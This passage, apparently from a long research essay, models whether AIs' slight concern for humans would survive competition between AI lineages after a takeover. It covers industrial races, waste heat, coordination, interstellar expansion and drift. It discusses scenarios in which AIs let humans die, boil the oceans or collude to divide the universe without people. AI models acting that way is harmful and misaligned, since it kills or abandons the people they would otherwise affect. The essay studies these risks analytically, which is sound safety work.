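The total depends heavily on when the lineage starts paying. Starting one doubling earlier makes R(0) half as large, and so doubles the loss. Suppose it starts so early that sparing Earth takes half of its resources. The share it gives up is 1/2 in the first generation, 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third. These shares are too large to add up, so we have to multiply what is left of the odds after each generation:

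1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.29

The odds fall to about 29% of their initial value and then stop falling. If half the lineages had the concern at the start, a little over a fifth have it at the end. Nearly all of the drop comes in the first five generations, with the odds at 37.5% of their initial value after two and 30% after five. If c is all the sunlight that lands on Earth, the lineage is still about 30 doublings away from owning the Sun's whole output.

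This calculation assumes that the lineage's resources still double every generation even though it gives some away. If its spending has to come out of the resources it already has, the outcome depends on when in each generation it spends them. Spreading the same spending evenly through each generation would give almost the same result, leaving the lineage with about 28% of the resources it would otherwise have had. If it spent at the start of each generation instead, it would give up half its resources, double the other half, and end up back where it started, while its rivals doubled every time.

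A lineage that gives up a fixed amount c at the start of each generation ends up with 1 − 2c/R(0) times the resources of a rival that gives up nothing. If sparing Earth uses a tenth of the lineage's initial resources each generation, the lineage finishes 20% behind, and if it uses a quarter, the lineage finishes with half as much as its rival. At half, the lineage never grows, and above half, it shrinks until it can no longer spare Earth. The disadvantage of sparing one planet is therefore limited only for a lineage that gains more than it spends on Earth from the beginning.

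## What sparing humans costs during a race between AIs on Earth

Sparing Earth takes the largest share of a lineage's resources at the start, when everything it owns is on Earth. If several lineages are racing for control of the Solar System, a small loss also matters most then, because no lineage has yet secured territory that the others can't take.

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would take about a month. He also pointed out that going a couple of days faster barely increases what AIs as a whole end up with, but can give one of them a much larger share. In a war between powerful AIs, each might need to grow quickly or seize resources from humans to win. Christiano thought this was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, more likely than indifferent AIs killing people as a side effect.

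Greenblatt describes the same danger in his notes for Redwood Research. He thinks a tiny motivation to spare humans could usually keep people alive through the AIs' industrial expansion, except in a massive industrial race between AIs that can't coordinate, if sparing humans would take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources. He gives this and his other exceptions a combined probability of about 20%, with no separate figure for the race.

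### How far behind a delay leaves a competitor

Suppose two lineages both double their industry in a time d, and one of them runs τ behind because it took the trouble to keep Earth livable. After a time t, the first has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d) and the second by 2^((t − τ)/d). The second lineage's size as a fraction of the first's is therefore

2^((t − τ)/d) / 2^(t/d) = 2^(−τ/d)

The t cancels, so the ratio of their sizes stays the same as long as both keep doubling at the same pace. If industry doubles every year, a month's delay makes that ratio 2^(−1/12), or 0.944, so the late lineage is about 6% smaller than its rival. If industry doubles every month, the same delay makes it half its rival's size.

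| Delay | Industry doubles every year | Every six months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.2% smaller | 0.4% | 2% |
| One week | 1.3% | 2.6% | 15% |
| One month | 6% | 11% | 50% |

The smallest loss in the table is about two million times a billionth. If industry doubles every year, an AI willing to give up at most a billionth of its resources could accept a delay of 0.05 seconds, and one willing to give up at most a trillionth could accept 45 microseconds. Without rivals, the first could wait five and a half years and the second two days.

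An AI with a slight concern for humans would therefore let people die rather than fall a day behind. Its concern would survive, because selection can't act on a concern that doesn't affect what the AI does. Only an AI that valued humans at several percent of everything it expected to own would accept a month's delay, and selection would act on its concern only once. If half the lineages had the concern and fell 6% behind the rest, they would still hold 48.6% of all resources.

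### How fast an AI-run economy could double

These losses depend on the doubling time as much as on the delay. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated how fast an economy could grow if AIs and robots did all the work. He used John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow when it reinvests everything it makes. He applied it to US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each one holds. He found that, with 2017 production methods, output could double roughly every year.

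The first part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that a robot costs $30,000 to make, that mining gets harder as the best deposits run out, and that new factories take months to build. Binder got a doubling time of 1.2 years if factories run around the clock with realistic breaks for maintenance, and nine months if they never stop. The third part lets AIs change how they make things, using only technology that already exists or once did. They could do without offices, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and bring back older methods that needed more workers but less equipment. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is four to eight months.

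*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, also gives a doubling time of about a year soon after AI can do all human work. It suggests that the doubling time could fall to weeks as technology nears its limits.

Growth would be slower at first, since today's economy has few robots and is mostly set up to make things for people. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, then another two to double again. Some robot production is already growing faster. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates 16,000 humanoid robots for 2025, with output doubling every six months. But that growth starts from a very small base, and factories can double robot output much sooner than a whole economy can double its mines and power plants.

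If industry doubles every four months, a month's delay would leave a lineage 16% smaller than its rival. But the delay would probably shrink as growth sped up, as Christiano also assumed, because much of it would be spent on extra construction, which a faster industry would finish sooner. If a lineage had to use up a tenth of its industry, once, to keep Earth livable, it would fall 0.15 doubling times behind. That is eight weeks if industry doubles every year and less than five days if it doubles every month, but the loss is 10% either way. For a lineage to fall a full month behind when industry doubles every month, it would have to use up half its industry.

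Protecting the climate could also slow growth for years. In Binder's model, an economy that runs on fossil fuels can grow at a rate of 0.79 per year, compared with 0.50 for nuclear power and 0.45 for solar panels with batteries. These rates leave out construction delays. A lineage that used nuclear power for humans' sake would be 25% smaller than a fossil-fueled rival after one year and 58% smaller after three. The selection coefficient against it would be 0.29 per year, so the ratio of its size to the rival's would halve every 2.4 years.

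This disadvantage would shrink as oil ran out. Binder calculates that quadrupling the economy would use up most of the world's oil, and that if extracting oil and gas took five times as much equipment, the fossil-fueled economy would grow at only 0.58 per year. The odds would then halve about every nine years. Keeping people alive might not require giving up fossil fuels altogether, but Binder thinks burning coal on this scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

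### Heat on a shared planet

Even without fossil fuels, an industry that kept doubling would eventually overheat the planet. *Waste Heat and Habitability* follows this kind of growth to the point where a planet loses its liquid water. After about thirteen doublings of today's energy use, or thirteen years at one doubling a year, industry would give off as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, enough to warm the planet by nearly 50 °C.

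A lineage can't prevent this by holding back while others expand. Suppose lineages that own half of all industry stop expanding on Earth, while the others keep doubling every year. The lineages that stopped would lose their place in the race, and Earth would still reach any given level of heat at most a year later than if all of them had kept doubling.

Greenblatt gives the example of AIs that boil the oceans during a race, leaving people able to survive only in huge shelters. The lineages that care about humans would then have to provide those shelters. At 10 kilowatts per person, shelters for everyone would need 80 trillion watts, about four times the power humanity uses today. Once industry was producing enough heat to warm the planet by about 12 °C, the shelters would take only 0.3% of industry's power. But a lineage that owned 1% of that industry would need a third of its own power to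 shelter everyone. That share would fall as the lineage grew, but people would need the shelters immediately, when the share was largest.

### Whether an early loss would last

The 6% gap stays constant only while both lineages grow at the same steady rate. Forethought argues that growth could keep accelerating once AIs can use their output to make more workers. Bigger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones, so an early lead would widen.

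Forethought illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k sets how fast growth accelerates. Output reaches infinity at a fixed date, which no real economy could do, so the equation can hold only for a while. If one lineage follows this curve a month behind another, it is half as large when the leader is a month from that date. When the leader is a day from it, the late lineage is only about a thirtieth as large.

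The gap could close. Forethought's main doubt about its own argument is that followers can copy technology the leader had to invent, and it thinks the leader would struggle to stop them. Growth also slows when resources run out. If two lineages each had a fixed territory and filled it with solar collectors, the late one would finish a month after its rival and end up the same size.

An early loss would become permanent only if AIs claimed territory while they were still unequal. Forethought argues that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by taking the Solar System's resources while it was ahead. If AIs divided the Solar System in proportion to the size of their industries, a lineage that was 6% smaller than its rival would get 6% less, and would probably keep that disadvantage as it spread to other stars. If the first to arrive could take everything, a month's delay might decide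 the contest, and a single round could eliminate concern for humans. Forethought is unsure whether the race for space would be winner-takes-all.

### One dominant AI

If a single AI won quickly, there might be no race to affect humans. Soares told Christiano that he didn't particularly expect long fights over resources. He suspected they disagreed about how hard it would be for one AI to gain a large enough advantage to end such a fight quickly. If the winner had no rivals, selection between lineages would stop, at least until the winner's copies began to compete with each other. Whether humans survived would then depend mainly on whether the winner cared about them.

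An AI would need a long head start to win by growth alone. Binder points out that when output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Forethought considers a company with $1 trillion of equipment trying to overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. Even if the rest of the world didn't grow, the company would need nine doublings. To finish in nine months, before rivals caught up with its AI, it would have to double every month. Forethought thinks it's plausible but unlikely that a company could outgrow the world.

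Even a huge lead might not be enough to protect humans. If industry doubles every year, an AI that owns a share p of all industry and falls a month behind loses about (1 − p) × 6% of its share. An AI with 99% of all industry would lose about 0.06% of its share, or 600,000 billionths. The loss would fall below one billionth only if all its rivals together owned less than 17 billionths of the total. To spare humans with a loss that small, the AI would have to be able to stop its rivals from growing.

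It's not clear that any AI would get that far ahead. Another commenter on Soares's post thought it plausible that several groups would compete, but put the chance at no more than 80%. He compared them to the colonial powers, which fought each other while conquering other peoples, and expected the AIs to eventually negotiate a peace.

### A rule for every rival

A delay puts a lineage at a disadvantage only if its rivals don't wait too. If all of them agreed to delay by a month, each would shrink by the same factor and their relative sizes wouldn't change. The AIs as a group would still lose the galaxies that moved out of reach during that month, which make up 1.5 × 10^−11 of the reachable universe. The 6% that one lineage would lose by waiting alone is nearly four billion times larger.

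At that price, lineages willing to give up a billionth of their resources could compensate all the others for the month if they held 1.5% of the total. This would not work if many of the others were impatient, because they would want far more compensation.

One commenter on Soares's post pointed out that several AIs could agree to divide the universe and forget about humanity. Another replied that AIs might trade with humans too, and that it isn't obvious why AIs would find it easier to coordinate with each other than with people. But even an agreement that left humans out would help them if it ended the race, because an AI that no longer feared falling behind could act on even a very slight concern for humans.

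The difficulty is making everyone keep to the agreement. Binder describes the same problem for governments that might want to forbid a robot economy. If one country refuses to build one, the countries that do will gain a vastly larger industrial base. If the United States and China both refused, they would still have to stop everyone else, and the temptation to build one would never go away. AIs that agreed to limit their industry on Earth would face the same temptation.

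How much a cheater gains depends on how long it goes undetected. If industry doubles every year, a month of secret growth would make it 6% larger and a day would make it 0.2% larger. A penalty larger than this gain would remove the incentive to cheat. Cheating on this rule would also be hard to hide, since infrared sensors in orbit would easily detect any industry hot enough to threaten the oceans.

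AIs that wanted to spare Earth might also be able to enforce the rule through trade. Forethought argues that when larger economies grow faster, a trading bloc with more than half of the world's output could outgrow everyone it refused to trade with. If AIs that cared about humans made up such a bloc, they could exclude any lineage that didn't accept the rule. But Forethought points out that if 51 of 100 equal members can shut out the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later shut out the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to start excluding anyone, unless AI gave them a credible way to commit to staying together.

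### Whether AI agents cooperate today

Experiments with language models give mixed evidence about whether AIs would reach and keep such agreements. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), AI agents tended to cooperate when their instructions covered many rounds and one player's gain wasn't another's loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that were at least as cooperative as a typical person in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other. The models did worse in games where both players wanted to make the same choice but disagreed about which one. They did better when asked to predict their partner's move before choosing their own, and small changes to the instructions could affect their behavior.

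AIs that cooperate don't necessarily protect what they share. According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), AI agents in simulated markets can collude or divide the market between them without being explicitly told to. But when researchers gave groups of agents a renewable resource to manage, most of the groups failed to preserve it.

The experiment in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the race on Earth. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe may destroy everything they have left. Four of the five AI models tested contributed roughly an equal share whenever there was any risk. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk and contributing could only lose them units. Several could work out which choice would earn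 more on average, but they hardly changed their contributions. Their cooperation looked more like a habit than a response to the danger. In mixed groups, a single player who contributed too little in the last round could make the whole group miss the target.

Huynh and colleagues also used the results to calculate which models would spread if agents copied whoever earned more. In a population of six, all in one group, selection favored the model that paid the least. Everyone in a group shares the same pool and the same risk, so whoever pays less always earns at least as much as the others on average. In a population of 30, with groups drawn at random, selection favored a model that paid exactly its fair share when the risk was moderate or high.

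AIs racing on Earth would be more like the single group, because they would share one planet and compete with the same few rivals. They would also have less reason to cooperate than the players in the game, because AIs with no concern for humans would lose very little if they boiled the oceans, though it would be a catastrophe for humans.

People also tend to overuse shared resources, but *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) cites experiments in which they preserved a shared resource much better when they could punish each other. This supports enforcing a rule with penalties rather than relying on each AI's restraint. Today's models are weak evidence about whether Greenblatt's optimism about coordination is justified, because AIs capable of taking over would understand the stakes much better and might be able to inspect each other's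 code.

### Starting industry off Earth

AIs could avoid much of the conflict by building their heavy industry in space from the beginning. Launching the first factories would take little energy. Lifting 100,000 tonnes of equipment out of Earth's gravity with a perfectly efficient launch system takes about as much energy as humanity uses in five minutes. At 1% efficiency, it takes about nine hours' worth.

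It would be harder to make the space industry large enough in time. If the first factories in space were a thousandth the size of a lineage's industry on Earth, they would need ten doublings to match what it had on Earth at launch. A lineage that stopped growing on Earth at launch would fall too far behind to catch up. If it kept growing in both places at the same pace, its factories in space would remain a thousandth as large as those on Earth. The lineage would have to keep sending up large amounts of equipment, or find a way to grow faster in space, before the heat from its industry on Earth became too much for humans.

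Its rivals would soon have to leave Earth too, since machines also need to stay cool and Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Going from today's energy use to the Sun's total output takes about 44 doublings. Waste heat on Earth would become dangerous to humans around the tenth doubling, and by the thirteenth it would equal all the sunlight Earth absorbs. If factories in space could grow faster than factories on Earth by the tenth doubling, AIs would move there for their own advantage, and sparing Earth would hardly slow them down. If space factories took a few more doublings to reach that point, AIs with only a slight concern for humans would probably stay and keep growing, and most people would die within a few years.

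## How many generations selection would have

A race on Earth could end after a few dozen doublings of industry, but the AIs that survived it could keep competing for billions of years. Over enough billions of generations, even a selection coefficient (s) of a billionth would remove the concern for humans. AIs can copy themselves in seconds, but most of those copies wouldn't count towards the number of generations, because the copying would give selection nothing to act on.

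### What counts as a generation

Suppose two lineages each own half the computers in a data center, and only one cares about humans. Both copy themselves a thousand times a day, and each lineage's copies share the computers it already owns. After a year and 365,000 rounds of copying, each lineage still owns half the computers, so selection hasn't acted.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich make a broader objection of this kind to Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will make AIs selfish. They point out that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, and don't find his argument compelling as it stands.

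A generation here is a round in which lineages' shares of resources can change. Copying software counts if the copies compete for computers, for example because someone gives more machine time to the copies that did best. Retraining counts if the successor's performance affects how much its lineage controls. Doubling the number of factories counts because a lineage that doubles more slowly ends up with a smaller share. Founding a new colony also counts. Hanson, in his model of colonization, measures a generation from one landing to the next, which includes the time a colony grows before launching its seeds, the flight, and the time a seed needs to stop.

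Often only some of the resources are at stake in each round. If lineages compete for a fraction q of the total, and those with the concern do worse by a fraction c, then

s ≈ q × c

A data center that reassigns 1% of its machines every day takes a hundred days to produce as much selection as reassigning them all once. The amount of selection depends on how many times all the resources have been reassigned, regardless of how many copies AIs made in that time.

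### How many doublings growth allows

If lineages only grow and never take anything from each other, they soon run out of room for more generations. Ord estimates that humanity uses 12 trillion watts and that everything within reach could supply 4 × 10^46 watts. Growing from the first figure to the second takes about 111 doublings.

If a lineage diverts a constant share c of its income from growth while its rivals grow by a factor F, its final size is F^(−c) times theirs. Here F is 3.3 × 10^33. A lineage that diverted a billionth of its income would finish 77 billionths smaller than its rivals, and one that diverted a thousandth would finish 7% smaller. Dividing the same growth into shorter generations doesn't change these figures.

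This limit holds only while lineages keep what they gain. Hanson's colonists lose nearly all the seeds they launch, so a lineage can go through far more generations than its final size suggests. For AIs spreading through space, the number of generations therefore depends more on how many hops they make from one colony to the next than on how many times they double.

### Launching straight from the Solar System

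Armstrong and Sandberg designed a way to reach other galaxies in very few hops. Once a swarm of mirrors around the Sun is supplying power, long electromagnetic launchers fire probes directly at every galaxy within range. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can use material from an asteroid to build copies of itself and other equipment. They assume the replicator weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms, partly because a one-gram acorn can build an oak tree. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design that used much more conservative technology.

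The probe has to carry a rocket to slow itself down, because nothing at its destination can do that. The type of rocket determines how fast the probe can travel and how many galaxies it can reach before cosmic expansion carries them too far away.

| Braking rocket | Speed | Launch mass with a 30-gram replicator | Probes per galaxy | Galaxies reached | Launch time, 30 grams | Launch time, 500 tonnes |
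|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 2 | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 2 | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 40 | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launch times assume that the swarm's whole output goes into the project. The totals are below Ord's 20 billion galaxies partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright ones.

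On arrival, a replicator takes apart a planet, builds another swarm and launches slower probes to all the stars in its galaxy at almost the same time. Nearly every star is then two or three generations of replicators from the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg think this leaves little room for the kind of selection in Hanson's model.

A single generation can still matter a great deal if the winner takes everything. In *Space races* (Sandberg 2018), two groups launch from the same place at the same time, and each can see the other's actions. The richer group sends a faster probe to every destination and wins them all. A lineage that left Earth its sunlight would be poorer by a fraction of 4.5 × 10^−10, so by this reasoning it could lose every galaxy. But it could match its rivals' speed by launching ten microseconds later, and over a journey of billions of years, chance differences between the probes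 would almost certainly be larger than that delay.

Delaying launch by a month to keep Earth livable would do more damage. If luck typically shifts each arrival by about a year, a lineage that launches a month late reaches about 48% of the galaxies before an equally fast rival does. The delay causes a one-time drop of about 9% in its odds of arriving first, roughly the drop that an s of 10^−10 would produce over a billion generations.

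### Whether the direct launch would work

Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of their design. At 99% of light speed, hitting a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe. The number of probes needed rises exponentially with the density of such grains. If the grains were ten times as common as they assume, reaching each of the most distant galaxies would take hundreds of trillions of probes instead of 40. AIs would then need to shield their probes or make shorter trips.

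Dust is much thicker inside galaxies than between them. In a 2014 MIRI interview, *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, Sandberg estimated that an unshielded probe could travel only about a thousand parsecs (3,300 light-years) through a galaxy, compared with billions of light-years outside. Probes launched from the Sun might therefore fail before leaving the Milky Way. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest setting up a few launch sites just outside the galaxy, which would add perhaps one or two generations.

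Rockets are a problem mainly if replicators are heavy. Sandberg told MIRI that with a 500-tonne replicator and a fusion reactor 45% less efficient than planned, launching all the probes would take a billion years. By then, according to Ord, about a fifth of the galaxies now reachable would be out of range. AIs facing that delay would probably spread to nearby stars first and launch from many places at once.

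Others doubt that anyone could take Mercury apart so quickly. A commenter on a script about the plan, written for the video channel Rational Animations, calculated that doing it within about a year would mean removing a thousand tonnes of rock and metal an hour from every square meter. The plan calls for removing most of the planet in four years, which would still mean roughly a hundred tonnes an hour from every square meter. Another commenter thought that coordinating so many machines would become unmanageable, though a third replied that each machine would only need to track its neighbors. Slower mining would delay the launch without adding generations.

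Competition might add some generations. Sandberg acknowledges in *Space races* that the original plan wasn't designed for speed, and that rivalry could lead AIs to choose differently. In one of his examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources launches immediately for a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group would need 361 years to get there directly, but it can arrive after 214 years if it first collects resources from nearby stars and then sends a much faster probe.

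Stops can also extend a probe's range, because cosmic expansion gradually slows anything that coasts. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light could travel 86% farther if it stopped every billion years to accelerate again. He suggests that convenient places to refuel might be about 330 million light-years apart, so reaching the edge of the reachable universe would take around 50 hops. Faster probes gain less from stopping, and AIs that can already travel close to the speed of light can't go much faster. His analysis therefore implies that competitors would have a reason to make some extra hops, but not to stop at every star.

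### Hopping between galaxies and stars

There would be more generations if probes could travel only as far as the next galaxy. If Ord's 20 billion galaxies were spread evenly through the reachable universe, they would be about 10 million light-years apart, and reaching the edge would take about 1,700 hops. Galaxies cluster together, though, and if the typical hop were 3 million light-years, it would take 5,500 hops.

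Hopping from star to star would give by far the most generations. If each hop covered 10 light-years, crossing ten billion light-years would take a billion generations. That is a generous upper limit, because most of the route has hardly any stars. A path across a thousand galaxies, each 100,000 light-years wide, would pass through only 100 million light-years of closely spaced stars, enough for 10 million hops.

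Stopping also takes time. Sandberg allows about 40 years for colonists to put a new system's resources to use. If a hop of 10 light-years takes 10 years and each stop takes 40, the colonists average a fifth of the speed of light and can never get farther than 3.3 billion light-years. AIs that launched directly would have claimed those galaxies long before the colonists arrived. A billion generations at the frontier would therefore require direct launches to be impossible and stops to be very short.

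Filling a single galaxy takes far fewer generations than crossing the universe star by star. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, describes a scheme by the physicist Greg Matloff in which probes wait for another star to drift close before moving on. Each occupied system founds another about every 500,000 years, so the number of occupied systems reaches 68.7 billion after 36 doublings, or 18 million years.

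Probes also might not survive very long chains of copying. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that any self-replicating system with imperfect parts accumulates errors. He finds that when resources and lifespans are finite, even the best design eventually breaks down, so each civilization's probes would fill only a small sphere around its home. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) rejects this, arguing that probes could copy their instructions accurately enough to stop errors from building up. If Kowald is right, selection would have few generations because the expansion would stop.

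### Combining the counts with s

The table shows how much of the original odds of having the concern would remain after each number of generations. It assumes the concern slows a lineage by the same fraction in every generation. The second row uses Earth's share of the Sun's light.

| s | Direct launch (3 generations) | Growth to the reachable universe (111) | Galaxy to galaxy (5,000) | Star to star (1 billion) | Generations for the odds to halve |
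|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−12 | over 99.999% | over 99.999% | over 99.999% | 99.9% | 690 billion |
| 4.5 × 10^−10 | over 99.999% | over 99.999% | over 99.999% | 64% | 1.5 billion |
| 10^−6 | over 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.5% | practically none | 690,000 |
| 10^−3 | 99.7% | 89% | 0.7% | practically none | 690 |

If concern for humans slows a lineage by 4.5 × 10^−10 per generation, which is Earth's share of the sunlight, a few thousand generations have no measurable effect. Even the billion generations of star hopping leave nearly two thirds of the original odds, so a concern that half the lineages had at the start would still be present in 39% of them. Galaxy hopping threatens the concern only if it slows a lineage by about a thousandth at every stop, which is two million times Earth's share of the sunlight.

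For a concern limited to humans, the table overstates the effect, since colonies in other galaxies have no humans nearby to protect. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates that if a civilization expands faster than about 26% of the speed of light, most of the volume it eventually fills can never send a signal back to its home galaxy. AIs there could still care about humans, but they couldn't use any resources to protect Earth.

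### A crowded region that never stops competing

The claim that an AI's small concern for humans would persist is hardest to defend within the Solar System, because AIs that had filled it might go on competing for the same matter and sunlight until the Sun dies in about five billion years. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* repeats an estimate that unchecked probes would consume the galaxy within 150 generations and then cannibalize each other. That competition would have no natural end, and software could make each round very short.

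If everything in the Solar System changed hands once a year, there would be five billion generations, and an s of 4.5 × 10^−10 would reduce the odds to about a tenth of their original value. If it changed hands every day, there would be 1.8 trillion generations, and the same s would eliminate the concern. With an s of a trillionth, daily turnover would leave about 16% of the original odds, but turnover every second would eliminate the concern.

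A commenter on the LessWrong post *Deconfusing AI and evolution* expected selection among superintelligent AIs to be so weak that its effects might not be measurable in the Solar System before the Sun dies. With yearly turnover, this expectation is about right for an s of a trillionth, which would lower the odds by 0.5% over that time. The expectation would be wrong for AIs that leave Earth all its sunlight and fall behind by the same fraction every year.

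That would require resources to keep changing hands, though, and running new software on the same computers wouldn't be enough. The odds would halve before the Sun died only if the AIs collectively lost and regained everything they owned about once every three years. If s were a trillionth, they would have to do so every two and a half days.

Sandberg assumes in *Space races* that nobody could profitably seize resources someone else had claimed. An owner able to turn matter into energy could threaten to destroy the resources before an invader got them, leaving the invader with a loss. The threat wouldn't stop an attacker that wanted something other than resources. In the earlier interview, Sandberg had also called it an open question whether defenders or invaders have the advantage. AIs could also lose resources peacefully, by being outbid for energy or computers. But a lineage that owned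 solar collectors and used no more energy than they produced could avoid being displaced, however quickly its rivals changed.

The concern would also have to keep putting its carriers at a disadvantage. It wouldn't if every lineage contributed equally, or if the spending didn't reduce growth. The fraction of resources spent on it would have to stay large enough to matter, too. Suppose the competing lineages together owned a whole galaxy, and those with the concern shared the burden. Sheltering eight billion people at 10 kilowatts each would take about 2 × 10^−24 of the galaxy's power. Even if everything changed hands once a year for a trillion years, the odds would fall by only a few trillionths. A lineage that owned just a small part of the galaxy and sheltered everyone by itself would fall behind much faster.

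ryan b raised the more serious possibility that caring about humans would slow the software itself. If it added one step in every million to an AI's work, and AIs competed on speed alone, s would be about a millionth. If the whole population were replaced every day, the odds of an AI having the concern would halve every 1,900 years, and the concern would disappear long before the Sun did. But an AI could keep the concern only in the few copies that control its property and make its long-term plans, which don't need to compete on speed every day.

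## Whether a neutral concern would last

A concern for humans could disappear even if it doesn't slow its lineage down, because chance can eliminate a neutral trait as well as spread it. Copying errors can also eliminate it, even without competition between lineages.

### How many lineages it takes

Chance and selection are about equally strong when the effective number of lineages, N, times the selection coefficient, s, is 1. If leaving Earth its sunlight slows a lineage by 4.5 × 10^−10 per generation, selection outweighs chance only when more than about two billion lineages compete. If the concern slows a lineage by a trillionth per generation, more than about a trillion must compete.

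Only a few lineages might survive a takeover. With ten of them, N times s is 4.5 billionths, so the outcome is a lottery in which the concern's chance of taking over equals its starting share. If nine of the ten lineages have the concern, it eventually disappears 10% of the time, and if only one has it, 90% of the time. When a share p has it at the start, the average number of generations until all or none of the lineages have it is

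−2N × [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

If a neutral concern starts in half of N lineages, chance alone takes about 1.4N generations on average to spread it to all of them or eliminate it. That is about 14 generations for ten lineages and 1.4 billion for a billion.

The table shows how far chance typically moves the concern's share from a starting value of 50%. It uses two of the earlier generation counts: the 111 doublings needed to grow to the reachable universe and the 5,000 hops from galaxy to galaxy.

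| Competing lineages | After 111 generations | After 5,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | All or none have it | All or none have it |
| 1,000 | 16 percentage points | All or none have it (99% likely) |
| 1 million | 0.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 1 trillion | 0.0005 points | 0.004 points |

With a trillion lineages, selection would eventually outweigh chance, because N times s is 450. But over 5,000 generations, selection lowers the share of lineages with the concern by only 0.00006 percentage points, far less than chance typically moves it. Selection would need about 20 million generations to have as large an effect as chance. Until then, a very large population keeps almost exactly the mix it started with.

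A stable mix doesn't guarantee that people survive. If half the lineages care about humans, the other half could still take Earth unless someone stops them.

### Founder effects

When a few individuals start a new population, their traits may differ by chance from those of the population they left. Biologists call this a founder effect. If a share p of AIs have the concern and k AIs picked at random start a colony, the chance that no founder has it is (1 − p)^k. If half of AIs have the concern, that chance is 25% for two founders and about 0.1% for ten. If only 10% have it, the chance is 35% for ten founders.

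On an expanding frontier this happens repeatedly, because each colony's founders come from the colony before it. Suppose ten probes settle each new galaxy and their descendants send ten probes to the next. The effective population size along that route is about ten, even if trillions of AIs live farther back. If half of the first ten probes had the concern, then after an average of 14 hops either all or none of the lineages on the route would have it, and the same would be true in every later galaxy.

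If a thousand independent routes each start with an even mix of AIs with and without the concern, the concern takes over by chance on about 500 of them, give or take 16. Founder effects would therefore divide the universe into regions with and without the concern, but would hardly change how common it is overall.

Selection can also be strong at a frontier, as bacteria spreading across a dish show. *Disruption of bacteriophage integration site promotes rapid diversification of multicellular traits* describes how a successful lineage at the edge of a colony can fan out into its own sector. In its experiments, mutations that disabled genes controlling movement and biofilm growth kept appearing, which the study attributes to a higher mutation rate combined with strong selection at the edge. Those mutations greatly changed how the bacteria spread. An AI would gain no comparable advantage by dropping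 a concern worth a billionth, so whether the concern stayed at the frontier would probably depend on luck, unless it was linked to a more important trait.

The takeover itself is the founder effect that matters most for people alive today. If the takeover leaves a single lineage in control and that lineage has the concern, drift between lineages can no longer remove the concern, but copying errors still can.

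### Errors compared with selection

The copying error rate, μ, is the chance per generation that a successor fails to inherit the concern. If errors never restore it, the share of successors that still have it after T generations is

(1 − μ)^T

With an error rate of 1% per generation, about a third of successors still have the concern after 111 generations, and practically none have it after 5,000. If the rate is one in a million, 99.5% still have it after 5,000 generations.

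Copying can introduce errors even when selection has nothing to act on. Suppose an AI copies itself a thousand times a day on the same computers, always from the latest copy. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of losing the concern, the AI has a 31% chance of losing it within a year. It could avoid nearly all of this risk by making every copy from the same stored original, because errors would then not accumulate from one copy to the next.

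In one generation, errors reduce the concern's share, p, by μ × p, while selection reduces it by s × p(1 − p). Errors therefore reduce it more than selection does whenever μ is larger than s × (1 − p). That is always true if μ is larger than s, but a much smaller error rate is enough when nearly every lineage has the concern. If 99.9% have it and s is 4.5 × 10^−10, any error rate above 4.5 × 10^−13 is enough.

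Biologists have made the same comparison for abilities that organisms stop using. *The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis* (2007) models a population that can adjust to changes in its environment but rarely needs to. The time until it loses this ability depends mainly on the term

1 / (μ + s/2)

where s is the advantage of losing it. With s at 4.5 × 10^−10 and no errors, this term is 4.4 billion generations. An error rate of one in a million reduces it to about a million.

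Population size makes little difference in this model because only its logarithm enters the calculation. For example, when the trait is neutral and errors are rare, a population of N lineages produces N × μ errors per generation, and each has a 1/N chance of spreading to the whole population. The N cancels, so a version without the trait takes over about once every 1/μ generations at any population size.

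Judging by the same model, the concern might last if AIs occasionally needed it to survive. In the model, an environmental change occasionally kills every individual without the ability. If about 18 such changes happen in the time a large population would otherwise take to lose the ability, the population keeps it for an average of at least 100 million generations. In a group of linked populations, 1.3 changes in that time are enough.

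AIs could get the same effect by inspecting each other's goals and shutting down any lineage that had lost the concern. If losing it would otherwise take a million generations, one inspection every 55,000 generations would be enough. But AIs with the concern would need the power to enforce this and would have to think it worth the trouble.

### What cells can select against

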